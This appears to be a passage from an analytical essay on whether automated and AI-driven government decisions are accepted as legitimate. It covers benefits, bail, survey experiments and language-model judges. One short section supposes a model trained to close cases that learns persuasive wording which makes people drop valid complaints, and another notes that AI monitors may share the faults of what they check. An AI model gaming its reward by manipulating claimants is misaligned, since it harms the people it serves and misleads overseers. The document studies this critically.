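Estonia's Social Insurance Board offers most new parents their family benefits before they ask. Once a child's birth and name are registered, the system searches existing records and sends the parent an offer to confirm. *Pro-active Family Benefits* (OECD OPSI, 2019), the Estonian state's own account, describes the idea as "congratulations on having a baby, here are your benefits!" Nortal, a company that worked on the system and has an interest in the comparison, says officials previously spent up to 65 minutes on one person's application.

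Riigi Teataja's *Family Benefits Act* normally requires an application, but parliament added an exception for these grants that took effect in September 2019, a month before the first offers went out. The system handles only families whose records contain enough information to decide the case. Other families can still apply through the board's website, by post or in person. Records also can't determine which parent should get the money when the parents disagree. In 2020 Estonia's Supreme Court struck down part of the Act because it prevented the board from deciding such a case without the consent of the parent already being paid.

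Few parents would complain about receiving money they are owed, so the absence of protest is weak evidence that they accept automation. According to Via Baltica's *Estonia*, the same board also cancelled payments for nearly 3,000 children, most of them living abroad, between 2019 and the time of the report. Whether staff or software found these families, a record of where a child lives can be used to cancel a payment as well as to grant one. An automatic grant can also lead to debt, as the Dutch childcare allowance did when the state paid parents in advance and later disputed their claims.

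### New Jersey's risk score

New Jersey changed its bail law and adopted a risk score at the same time. Judges used to set money bail, so a poor defendant accused of a minor offence could stay in jail while a richer and more dangerous one went home. In 2014 the legislature passed the bail reform, and voters approved a constitutional amendment that let judges hold dangerous defendants without bail. Since January 2017 judges have received a Public Safety Assessment, the score tested in Dane County, and have largely stopped using money bail. Court officers supervise people after release, as the New Jersey Judiciary explains.

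The number of people in jail awaiting trial has fallen by more than 40 per cent, according to Arnold Ventures' *Public Safety Priorities in New Jersey*. Arnold Ventures campaigns for the reform, and its founders' earlier foundation developed the score. A judicial committee that reviewed the reform in 2023 credited both the score and the reduced use of money bail. We can't tell from the jail figures alone how much each contributed, because jail numbers will fall somewhat when a state tells judges to stop demanding bail that poor people can't afford, even without a score.

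The reform is still in use and covered 19,463 defendants in the first half of 2025. The New Jersey Judiciary lists amendments that restricted release for some gun offences in 2022 and some car thefts in 2023. These changes concerned which crimes should lead to detention, so legislators seem to have been arguing mainly about the policy rather than the formula. Judges also still make the decision, so the public can blame a person rather than the software.

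### Granting and accusing

People seem likely to accept automation more readily when it pays them a benefit than when it accuses them of fraud. The closest experimental evidence is in Martin and Waldman's *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022). They ran nine online surveys with 4,227 American respondents, who read short descriptions of decisions by companies, such as hiring someone or paying an insurance claim. Respondents rated how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate, from −100 to 100. The researchers varied the details at random so that they could estimate how much each one affected the ratings.

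| Description of the algorithm's decision | Bad outcome for the person | Good outcome for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | −4 | 33 |
| The person can appeal | 18 | 36 |
| It was partly based on race | −44 | −34 |
| It was partly based on race, and the person can appeal | −33 | −25 |

A good outcome raised the average rating by 37 points, but by only 27 for the two most important kinds of decision, hiring and insurance. The right to appeal added 22 points after a bad outcome and almost nothing after a good one. Neither an appeal nor a good outcome made a decision based on race acceptable. If that carries over to government, a parent who learned that the Dutch model had used her nationality in scoring her might object even if her allowance arrived on time.

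These results show that people prefer good outcomes, but not that they accept automation more when the outcome is good. Suppose people rate approvals at 40 and refusals at 0 when an official decides, and at 30 and −10 when a computer decides. They prefer approvals whoever decides, and automation lowers the rating by 10 points for approvals and refusals alike. To show that a good outcome makes automation more acceptable, a study would have to find that automation lowers ratings less for approvals than for refusals, so it needs to include human decisions of both kinds.

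Gizem Yalcin and colleagues made that comparison in ten studies of consumers, published in 2022, and found the reverse. People reacted less warmly to an acceptance from an algorithm than to one from a person, and the difference was smaller for rejections. The researchers think people take more pride in an acceptance when a person judged them worthy. This explanation fits a club membership better than a child benefit that every parent gets. Even so, the evidence does not support the claim that people mind automation less when it brings good news. None of these studies tested an accusation, which is worse than a refusal because it adds blame and may leave the person to prove their innocence.

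There is still a good argument from legitimacy for automating grants first. A parent whom a program wrongly pays has money while the agency sorts out the mistake, but one whom it wrongly accuses may lose her income in the meantime.

### A human judge, or the appearance of one

Most other experiments compare human and automated decisions directly. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people about European Union budget decisions made by politicians alone, by AI alone, or by politicians using AI. Respondents thought politicians alone gave citizens the most say. They rated politicians using AI no differently from politicians alone on the quality of the process and its results, but tended to regard decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

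*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) describes two experiments with about 6,000 American adults. Participants read about a consumer dispute, a bail decision or a sentencing decision, and rated how fair the procedure was. The researchers varied whether the judge was a person or an AI system, whether the party got a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable. Human judges averaged 4.4 on a seven-point scale and AI judges slightly less, according to Innovation Origins.

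A hearing raised the ratings of both human and AI judges, which fits Tyler's theory that people value having their say. Respondents thought an AI judge that held a hearing or gave an interpretable decision could be about as fair as a human judge who did not. They seemed to prefer human judges mostly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough, and less because a human would understand the party's point of view. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker than the others. If it is right, the preference for human judges may fade as people come to think AI makes fewer mistakes.

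A follow-up study, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), tested the arrangement that most governments use, in which a human consults an algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision. In two experiments with 7,651 participants, some read about a judge who worked this way. Participants thought this was as fair as a human judge working alone, even when the judge barely examined the recommendation. According to the University of Hong Kong's summary of the study, the fairness gap closed completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among some others.

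European guidelines tell organisations not to fabricate human involvement. This experiment suggests why they might be tempted to, since an agency could win nearly as much acceptance by having an official glance at a screen as by having one read the file. An earlier study, *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022), gives some reason to think more involvement still helps. It compared four degrees of automation in policing, school admissions and refugee placement. People rated predictions with high human involvement as fairest and full automation as least fair.

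Waldman and Martin, in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, found something similar for public bodies. In their survey, 294 people rated algorithmic decisions and 305 rated human ones, on matters from potholes to parole. Each description included an error rate between 10 and 50 per cent. On the same scale from −100 to 100, algorithmic decisions averaged −26 if nobody oversaw the algorithm or told the public about it, −4 if the public was told, and 9 if the agency hired a professional to oversee it. Decisions by people alone averaged −9.

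Error rates varied independently of oversight, so adding an overseer raised ratings without reducing errors. The benefit over notice alone was largest for parole, at 19 points, and negligible for potholes. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the error rate lowered ratings by about 11 points for algorithms and about 15 for people. But in the survey about companies, human oversight had scored 6 points below notice alone. The wording and the decisions differed, and the conflicting results are a reason not to promise an agency any particular gain from adding a person.

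Explaining an automated decision has mixed effects on people's trust. In a 2023 study, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested explanations in two cases, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the reasons for a decision increased trust more than making the algorithm available to experts, but the effects were not consistent across the two cases. Trust in a decision is also not the same as accepting it as rightful.

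### Twenty seconds per decision

In the company surveys, people rated 20 to 30 descriptions in about ten minutes and received less than two dollars. The decisions they rated didn't affect their own income or require them to find old payslips. Someone who approves of an appeal process in a survey may feel differently after three hours on hold. Random assignment makes these studies good at isolating the effect of a detail such as an appeal, but they are poor at predicting how strongly that detail would affect someone whose rent depends on the decision.

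Respondents also know things that people in real cases usually don't. Waldman and Martin told their respondents how often the system was wrong. Michigan's claimants did not know that most of the fraud findings against people like them were false, and some did not know there was a finding against them.

Acceptance can come from ignorance. Waldman and Martin mention a theory that people may find an algorithm's decisions more legitimate because they cannot question them. Acceptance can also come from resignation, when a person believes a debt is wrong but has learned that complaining achieves nothing. In administrative records, both look like satisfaction. A minister could have cited most Robodebt repayments as proof that people accepted their debts.

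A hospital can turn down a kidney for a patient without the patient ever hearing about it. JD Supra's *GAO Recommends Reforms to Organ Transplantation Oversight* lists telling patients about these refusals among the proposed improvements. A patient who thinks no kidney has been available might be less content if she knew her surgeon had refused several.

Silence is better evidence of acceptance when people know how a system affects them and can object easily, with some chance of success. The kidney network came closer to this than any other body described here. It showed older patients that they would lose out under its plan, and it changed the plan after they protested. Their acceptance of the final version is therefore more meaningful than a jobseeker's failure to appeal.

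### What lasting systems have in common

The kidney ranking, Estonia's family benefits and New Jersey's bail reform all followed a public decision about the system's purpose. In each, someone can reject the computer's result before it takes effect: a surgeon or patient for kidneys, a parent for benefits, and a judge for bail. The kidney network and New Jersey's courts regularly publish results, so critics have figures to use in their arguments. All three systems also give people something they want, though some New Jersey defendants are detained and many kidney patients only wait longer.

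Experiments have tested some of these features and found that a good outcome, a right of appeal after a bad one, a hearing and a person with the final say can all raise ratings. The experiments described here did not test public participation or published audits, which take years and are hard to fit into a 20-second description. Kidney patients may therefore accept the ranking for some other reason, such as trust in doctors. A public body could find out more by telling some randomly chosen applicants how the public helped design a system, then comparing how many of them appeal with how many of the other applicants do. If fewer of the informed applicants appealed, the body would still need to check that they had not given up good cases.

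## What would more capable AI change?

Most of the systems described so far could do very little. Robodebt divided a person's total income by the number of fortnights, and Kentucky's bail tool added up points. Current language models can read a person's whole file alongside the statute, find a contradiction and write to the person to ask about it. That would have prevented some of the harm in the earlier cases. The rest came from people's choices, which better software might just have carried out more efficiently.

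| What went wrong | Example | What a more capable system could do |
|---|---|---|
| Crude calculation | Robodebt spread a yearly income evenly | Work out fortnightly income from payslips |
| No place for an important fact | An assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems | Read the whole file and connect the two facts |
| No usable reasons | Idaho's notices did not explain why care budgets had fallen | Write reasons, though perhaps not the real ones |
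| Program out of step with the law | Jobseeker software ignored the change from "must" to "may" | Find the mismatch, if someone asks for a comparison |
| Unlawful or harsh policy | The Dutch all-or-nothing rule | Apply the policy more thoroughly |
| Concealment | Australian officials misled the Ombudsman | Little, if officials also control what it reads |
| Ignored warnings | Human Services kept averaging after losing at the tribunal | Send another warning |
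| No remedy | Unemployed Poles could not appeal against their profile | Nothing, until the law provides an appeal |

More capable AI could also change policy indirectly, by reducing the staff time a careful method takes. Robodebt's planners used averaging partly to avoid the work of checking pay records. A system that could request those records from every employer would have removed that reason. But the records would also have shown that many people owed nothing, which would have reduced the savings the government was counting on.

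### A Robodebt file

The woman in the Robodebt example earned A$13,000 in half a year, lost her job, and truthfully reported no earnings while on benefit. Using her claim form and a payslip, a capable model could detect that she claimed when her job ended, and that A$13,000 is exactly 13 fortnights at her old wage. It could flag that her legal entitlement depends on what she earned in each fortnight, and draft a request to her employer for the dates she worked. If it found the same pattern in thousands of files, it could report that the method was at fault, which an officer reading one file at a time might never notice.

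Whether she received a debt notice would still depend on the model's instructions. If the department instructed the model to apply the approved rule whenever someone failed to reply, it would calculate a debt of A$2,275 and perhaps add a note that the figure looked doubtful. Somebody would then have to read the note and act on it. The government kept raising debts despite internal legal advice, tribunal rulings and a law firm's draft opinion against averaging, so there is little reason to think it would have acted on warnings from software it had bought to save money.

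A developer could train the model to refuse instructions that appear unlawful. This would have helped the woman, but it would also let a company's product block a minister's policy. Lawyers also often disagree about what is lawful, and one of the government's lawyers approved averaging as a last resort. It seems better to decide in advance who receives the model's warnings. If the warnings went to the woman and the Ombudsman as well as the department, officials would find them harder to ignore.

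With more capable AI, Robodebt could also have collected more money that nobody owed. Many people never answered because the letters went to old addresses. A better system might have found the new addresses, answered questions by phone and explained the debt politely. Some people would then have sent payslips to dispute the debt, but others would have paid it.

### Roles that AI has been given so far

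In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet and promised that it would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the government's website. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that it was still technically a chatbot in February 2026, and that an IT expert knew of no public evidence that it made decisions on its own. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that an AI minister had no basis in Albania's constitution, because a minister must be a person who answers to citizens.

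Diella's role in procurement remains unclear. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* expects it to help choose winning bids, but notes that the government has not published how the software will work. In November 2026, Rama described procurement run entirely by AI as an aim, according to 24 Orë's *IA do të jetë ndryshim loje* ("AI will be a game changer"). On 17 November, Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike* (2026) ("Digital revolution in public procurement") reported his statement that everything passes through Diella. This could mean that Diella files the tender documents or that it picks the winners.

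IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks. The investigation is continuing, and Diella's own development is not among the suspect tenders. Even an incorruptible evaluator could not prevent all such rigging, because if officials write a tender's conditions to suit one company, a model that scores every bid impartially will choose that company.

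Language models have had more practical influence in less visible roles. In 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew error-filled rulings that staff had drafted with AI tools. The tools had no formal power, but a draft becomes a ruling if a judge signs it without checking. In 2024 Nevada contracted with Google for a system to read transcripts of unemployment benefit appeals and recommend a result to the official who decides. The model's power depends on whether the official has time to read the transcript too.

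In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a private dispute-resolution organization, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both sides must agree to use it, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft award before issuing it. The parties' consent gives the arrangement a source of authority that a benefits office lacks, since claimants can't take their claims elsewhere.

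### GPT-4o and GPT-5 as judges

In *Judge AI* (2026), Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran tested language models on an appeal in a war crimes case that judges had already decided in an experiment. A military chief had supplied forces that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes. In the original experiment, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave the case papers to 31 US federal judges. They varied whether an earlier ruling supported the conviction and whether the defendant seemed remorseful or contemptuous. The defendant's attitude should have made no legal difference.

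Posner and Saran gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times. When the earlier ruling supported convicting the sympathetic defendant, the model always upheld the conviction, as did 91 per cent of law students in a related experiment. Only 40 per cent of the judges did so. Overall, sympathy affected the judges' decisions and precedent did not. The reverse was true of the model. But the model still upheld the conviction about three-quarters of the time when the earlier ruling pointed to reversal, so it did not follow precedent strictly.

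Posner and Saran infer that GPT-4o was probably a worse judge than the professionals, because it behaved like students and few people would want students as judges. This argument is weak because students may be worse judges in general and still answer one legal question better, especially when the judges had only an hour. Posner and Saran also concede that there may be no objective way to tell who decided better.

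Posner and Saran's second experiment in *Silicon Formalism* (2026) had a clearer standard. It used a car accident case in which the judge had to decide which of two states' laws applied. Kansas law capped the injured passenger's damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, while Nebraska law allowed the full $750,000. GPT-5 gave the answer the experiment's designers considered correct in all 200 runs, while the 61 federal judges in the original experiment did so 52 per cent of the time.

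Some of the judges' supposed errors may have been legitimate. In half the scenarios, the judges had to decide which state had the "most significant relationship" to the case, and Posner and Saran doubt that this loose test allowed only one answer. The judges also applied the cap less often than the law seemed to require, perhaps because they thought it unjust to a badly injured woman. Posner and Saran suggest that such departures may help the law develop and keep public support.

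The earlier cases show that strict obedience to legal texts can help or harm. A judge who read Australia's Social Security Act as strictly as GPT-5 read the accident case would have rejected Robodebt's averages. But the district court in Rotterdam sometimes departed from the all-or-nothing rule, and a model that always followed the Dutch Council of State would never have done so.

Posner and Saran can imagine AI settling low-stakes disputes that depend on mechanical rules, with human judges able to review the results. Their experiments support this limited use better than they support a general AI judge. Each experiment used a single invented or adapted case, with well-organized documents and no witnesses, whereas many benefit disputes are about whose account of the facts to believe.

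### Judging the judge by its opinions

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the law professor Eugene Volokh proposes a test that doesn't require anyone to understand how an AI judge works. A panel would read opinions without knowing which ones a machine had written. If the machine's opinions were at least as persuasive as those of human judges, Volokh thinks we should be willing to accept the machine as a judge. We already rely on what human judges write without examining how their brains work.

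The test suits appeals on points of law, where a judge mostly contributes the argument. It works less well when the facts are in dispute, because an opinion can persuade by leaving out the evidence against it. A panel judging a well-written decision about the woman's A$2,275 debt would also need her file to know that she had reported her earnings correctly.

Good reasoning may also be a poor sign of a correct result. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports human grades of language models' analyses of European Court of Human Rights cases. Across 60 graded analyses, the comprehensiveness of the reasoning had almost no correlation with whether the model had predicted the court's decision (r = 0.08). The sample is small, and the court's decision isn't necessarily right, but the finding counts against treating a thorough opinion as evidence that a model has reached the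 same result as a court would.

### Whether the reasons are real

A rule-based program can print the rule that determined its decision, but a language model's explanation may be a plausible justification for a result it produced in some other way.

The war crimes experiment contains two signs of this. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide the case according to each of five legal philosophies, some of which give moral and practical consequences far more weight than others. It upheld the conviction every time, but changed its justification to fit the philosophy. When they asked it to assess the ruling as a legal scholar rather than as a judge, the defendant's character did affect the result, but Posner and Saran found no mention of it in GPT-4o's explanations.

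The human judges did not mention sympathy either, so this fault is not unique to machines. A model is easier to test, though, because an agency can rerun a case with a single fact changed, while a judge cannot forget a case and decide it afresh. The agency could remove the claimant's nationality from a thousand old files and count how many results changed. Such a test can expose an influence that the explanations leave out, but only if someone suspects it and the agency allows the test.

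### The same answer for the same case

Equal treatment requires an agency to decide like cases alike. Older software usually did this, even when its decisions were wrong. A language model's answers to the same case can vary between runs, and even a small variation matters when thousands of people depend on the result. Suppose a model grants a borderline application 80 per cent of the time. Two people with identical applications would then get different results 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If the agency ran each application five times and used the majority result, that figure would fall to about 11 per cent.

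Repetition does not help if the model responds to irrelevant differences in wording. Waldon and colleagues (2025), whose work Posner and Saran summarise, found that slight changes in wording often led models to give markedly different answers to legal questions. This matters for benefit claims because claimants may describe the same problem in different words.

Some models change their answers even when the wording stays the same. In another 2025 study that Posner and Saran cite, Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme asked older models which party should win various invented disputes. Some models gave unstable answers to as many as half of the questions, even when set to vary as little as possible. GPT-5 gave the same answer every time in the accident case. Newer models may have largely overcome the problem in clear cases, but the accident study cannot show how they behave when the arguments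 are evenly balanced.

A model can also be consistent and wrong. When Posner and Saran ran the accident case on another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, it gave the designers' answer every time under the loose test and never under the strict rule. It seems to have applied the law of the state where both people lived, whatever the court's rule required. An office that used it would have treated everyone alike but decided half the scenarios wrongly.

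### Acceptance won by persuasion

A system that can explain a decision well can also persuade people to accept a bad one. Experiments have shown that conversations with language models can change people's opinions. Persuading someone to drop an appeal may be harder, because the person has more at stake and may know the decision is wrong. The risk is greatest for people who can't easily check the facts, such as someone asked about earnings from five years ago.

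If an agency rewarded a model for closing cases without a complaint, training could favour whatever wording made people give up, even if no official intended it. Complaints would fall, and the agency could report that satisfaction had risen. An independent reviewer would have to reopen a random sample of cases in which nobody complained to find out whether people had good reason to accept the agency's decisions.

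Abiri wants regulators to pursue legitimacy separately from safety and accuracy, and proposes three sensible principles: institutions that people already recognise as authoritative should set the rules for AI, officials should explain those rules in familiar terms, and people should be able to have a decision reviewed impartially. But AI's ability to persuade is an especially awkward problem for accounts that define legitimacy as public belief, because by that definition a system that talked everyone into trusting it would be legitimate.

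Abiri recognises that appearances can persuade people, and warns against "legitimacy-washing", in which organisations adopt legal forms that do not constrain them. He cites a 2021 study in China, where respondents thought policies more legitimate if the government followed legal forms, even without independent courts and even when the policy was online censorship. Of his principles, the second look protects best against this, provided that the reviewer is free to say that the public has been misled.

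### From advice to rule-making

How much a government risks by using AI depends on the role as well as the model.

| Role | Whom a mistake affects | How easily someone can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Advising an official | One person, or many if officials usually agree | Easily, if the official checks before deciding |
| Deciding individual cases | One person, or everyone with similar facts | An agency can repay money, but not months in jail |
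| Setting rules | Everyone the rule covers | A legislature can repeal the rule, but old decisions may stand |
| Supervising other systems | Everyone those systems affect | Only after somebody else discovers the failure |

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr conclude that American administrative law can accommodate machine learning both in individual decisions and in some rule-making. Officials would have to choose the system's goal, test how well the system met it, and remain responsible for the system. Their argument fits a model trained to predict missed court dates, because its designers must state the goal mathematically.

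It fits a language model less well, since written instructions may not control what the model does. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. The defendant's character still had no significant effect on its decisions, but the model stopped responding to precedent, although they hadn't asked it to. They suspect that its developer had trained it to stick to the law. A court that used such a model would be adopting a company's view of how judges should behave.

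In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that rule by algorithms, which he calls "algocracy", threatens legitimacy if citizens can neither follow nor influence how decisions are made. Better performance makes the threat worse because it gives governments a stronger reason to rely on systems that nobody understands. Danaher doubts that either resisting such systems or helping people keep up with them will fully solve the problem.

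The objection is strongest against AI that sets rules. A claimant can appeal against a wrong decision by pointing to the rule, but if a model writes the rule, she needs a political way to change it. Abiri suggests the public could write a "constitution" for an AI system. A legislature or agency would adopt it openly, publish its reasons and revise it through public procedures. Citizens would then have influence even if they could not follow every calculation. The proposal depends on the model's behaviour matching the text, which someone would have to keep testing.

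Testing every decision may require AI, and a faulty supervisor can do more harm than none if it gives false reassurance, as the Ombudsman's 2017 report on Robodebt did. AI supervisors may also share the faults of the systems they check. In the human rights study, models' grades for legal analyses tended to match one another more than they matched the human graders', so a second model's approval is weaker evidence than it looks. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models on grading other models' answers and found that rewording the instructions changed some of their verdicts on all four kinds of task.

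### Where the earlier cases become a poor guide

The evidence about institutions should still apply to more capable AI, because a minister can ignore a tribunal whatever software the department uses. Rystrøm and colleagues offer a useful test for whether the other evidence will apply. They argue that a technical difference matters to government when it changes what people can do, such as inspect a system's logic or contest its result, which better accuracy alone does not do.

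By this test, the Spanish ruling on BOSCO's source code has little bearing on language models. The billions of numbers that make up a language model contain no list of eligibility rules that anyone could compare with the law, so publishing them would reveal little. Testing the model repeatedly on altered cases would be more useful, but no court described here has had to decide whether people have a right to such tests.

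The research on human review may not apply to more capable AI either. Allegheny County's staff probably caught wrong scores because they had information that the tool lacked. If a model has read everything the reviewer has, and more, the reviewer loses that advantage. The model's written reasons might make its mistakes easier to spot or more convincing. We cannot tell which from studies in which judges received a number from 1 to 6 instead of written reasons.

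Welfare and sentencing cases are least useful as a guide to AI that makes policy. A statute sets out what a claimant is owed, so a court can find that Robodebt got it wrong, but no statute gives the correct balance between hospital spending and tax cuts. The kidney ranking is a closer comparison because the network had to choose between values that no calculation could reconcile. Even then, people had first agreed that somebody had to rank the patients.

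In all these cases, too, people could stop using the software. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers within months, because they still worked there and knew how to do the job. A government that had relied on AI for 20 years might find an equally serious fault and have nobody left who could take over.
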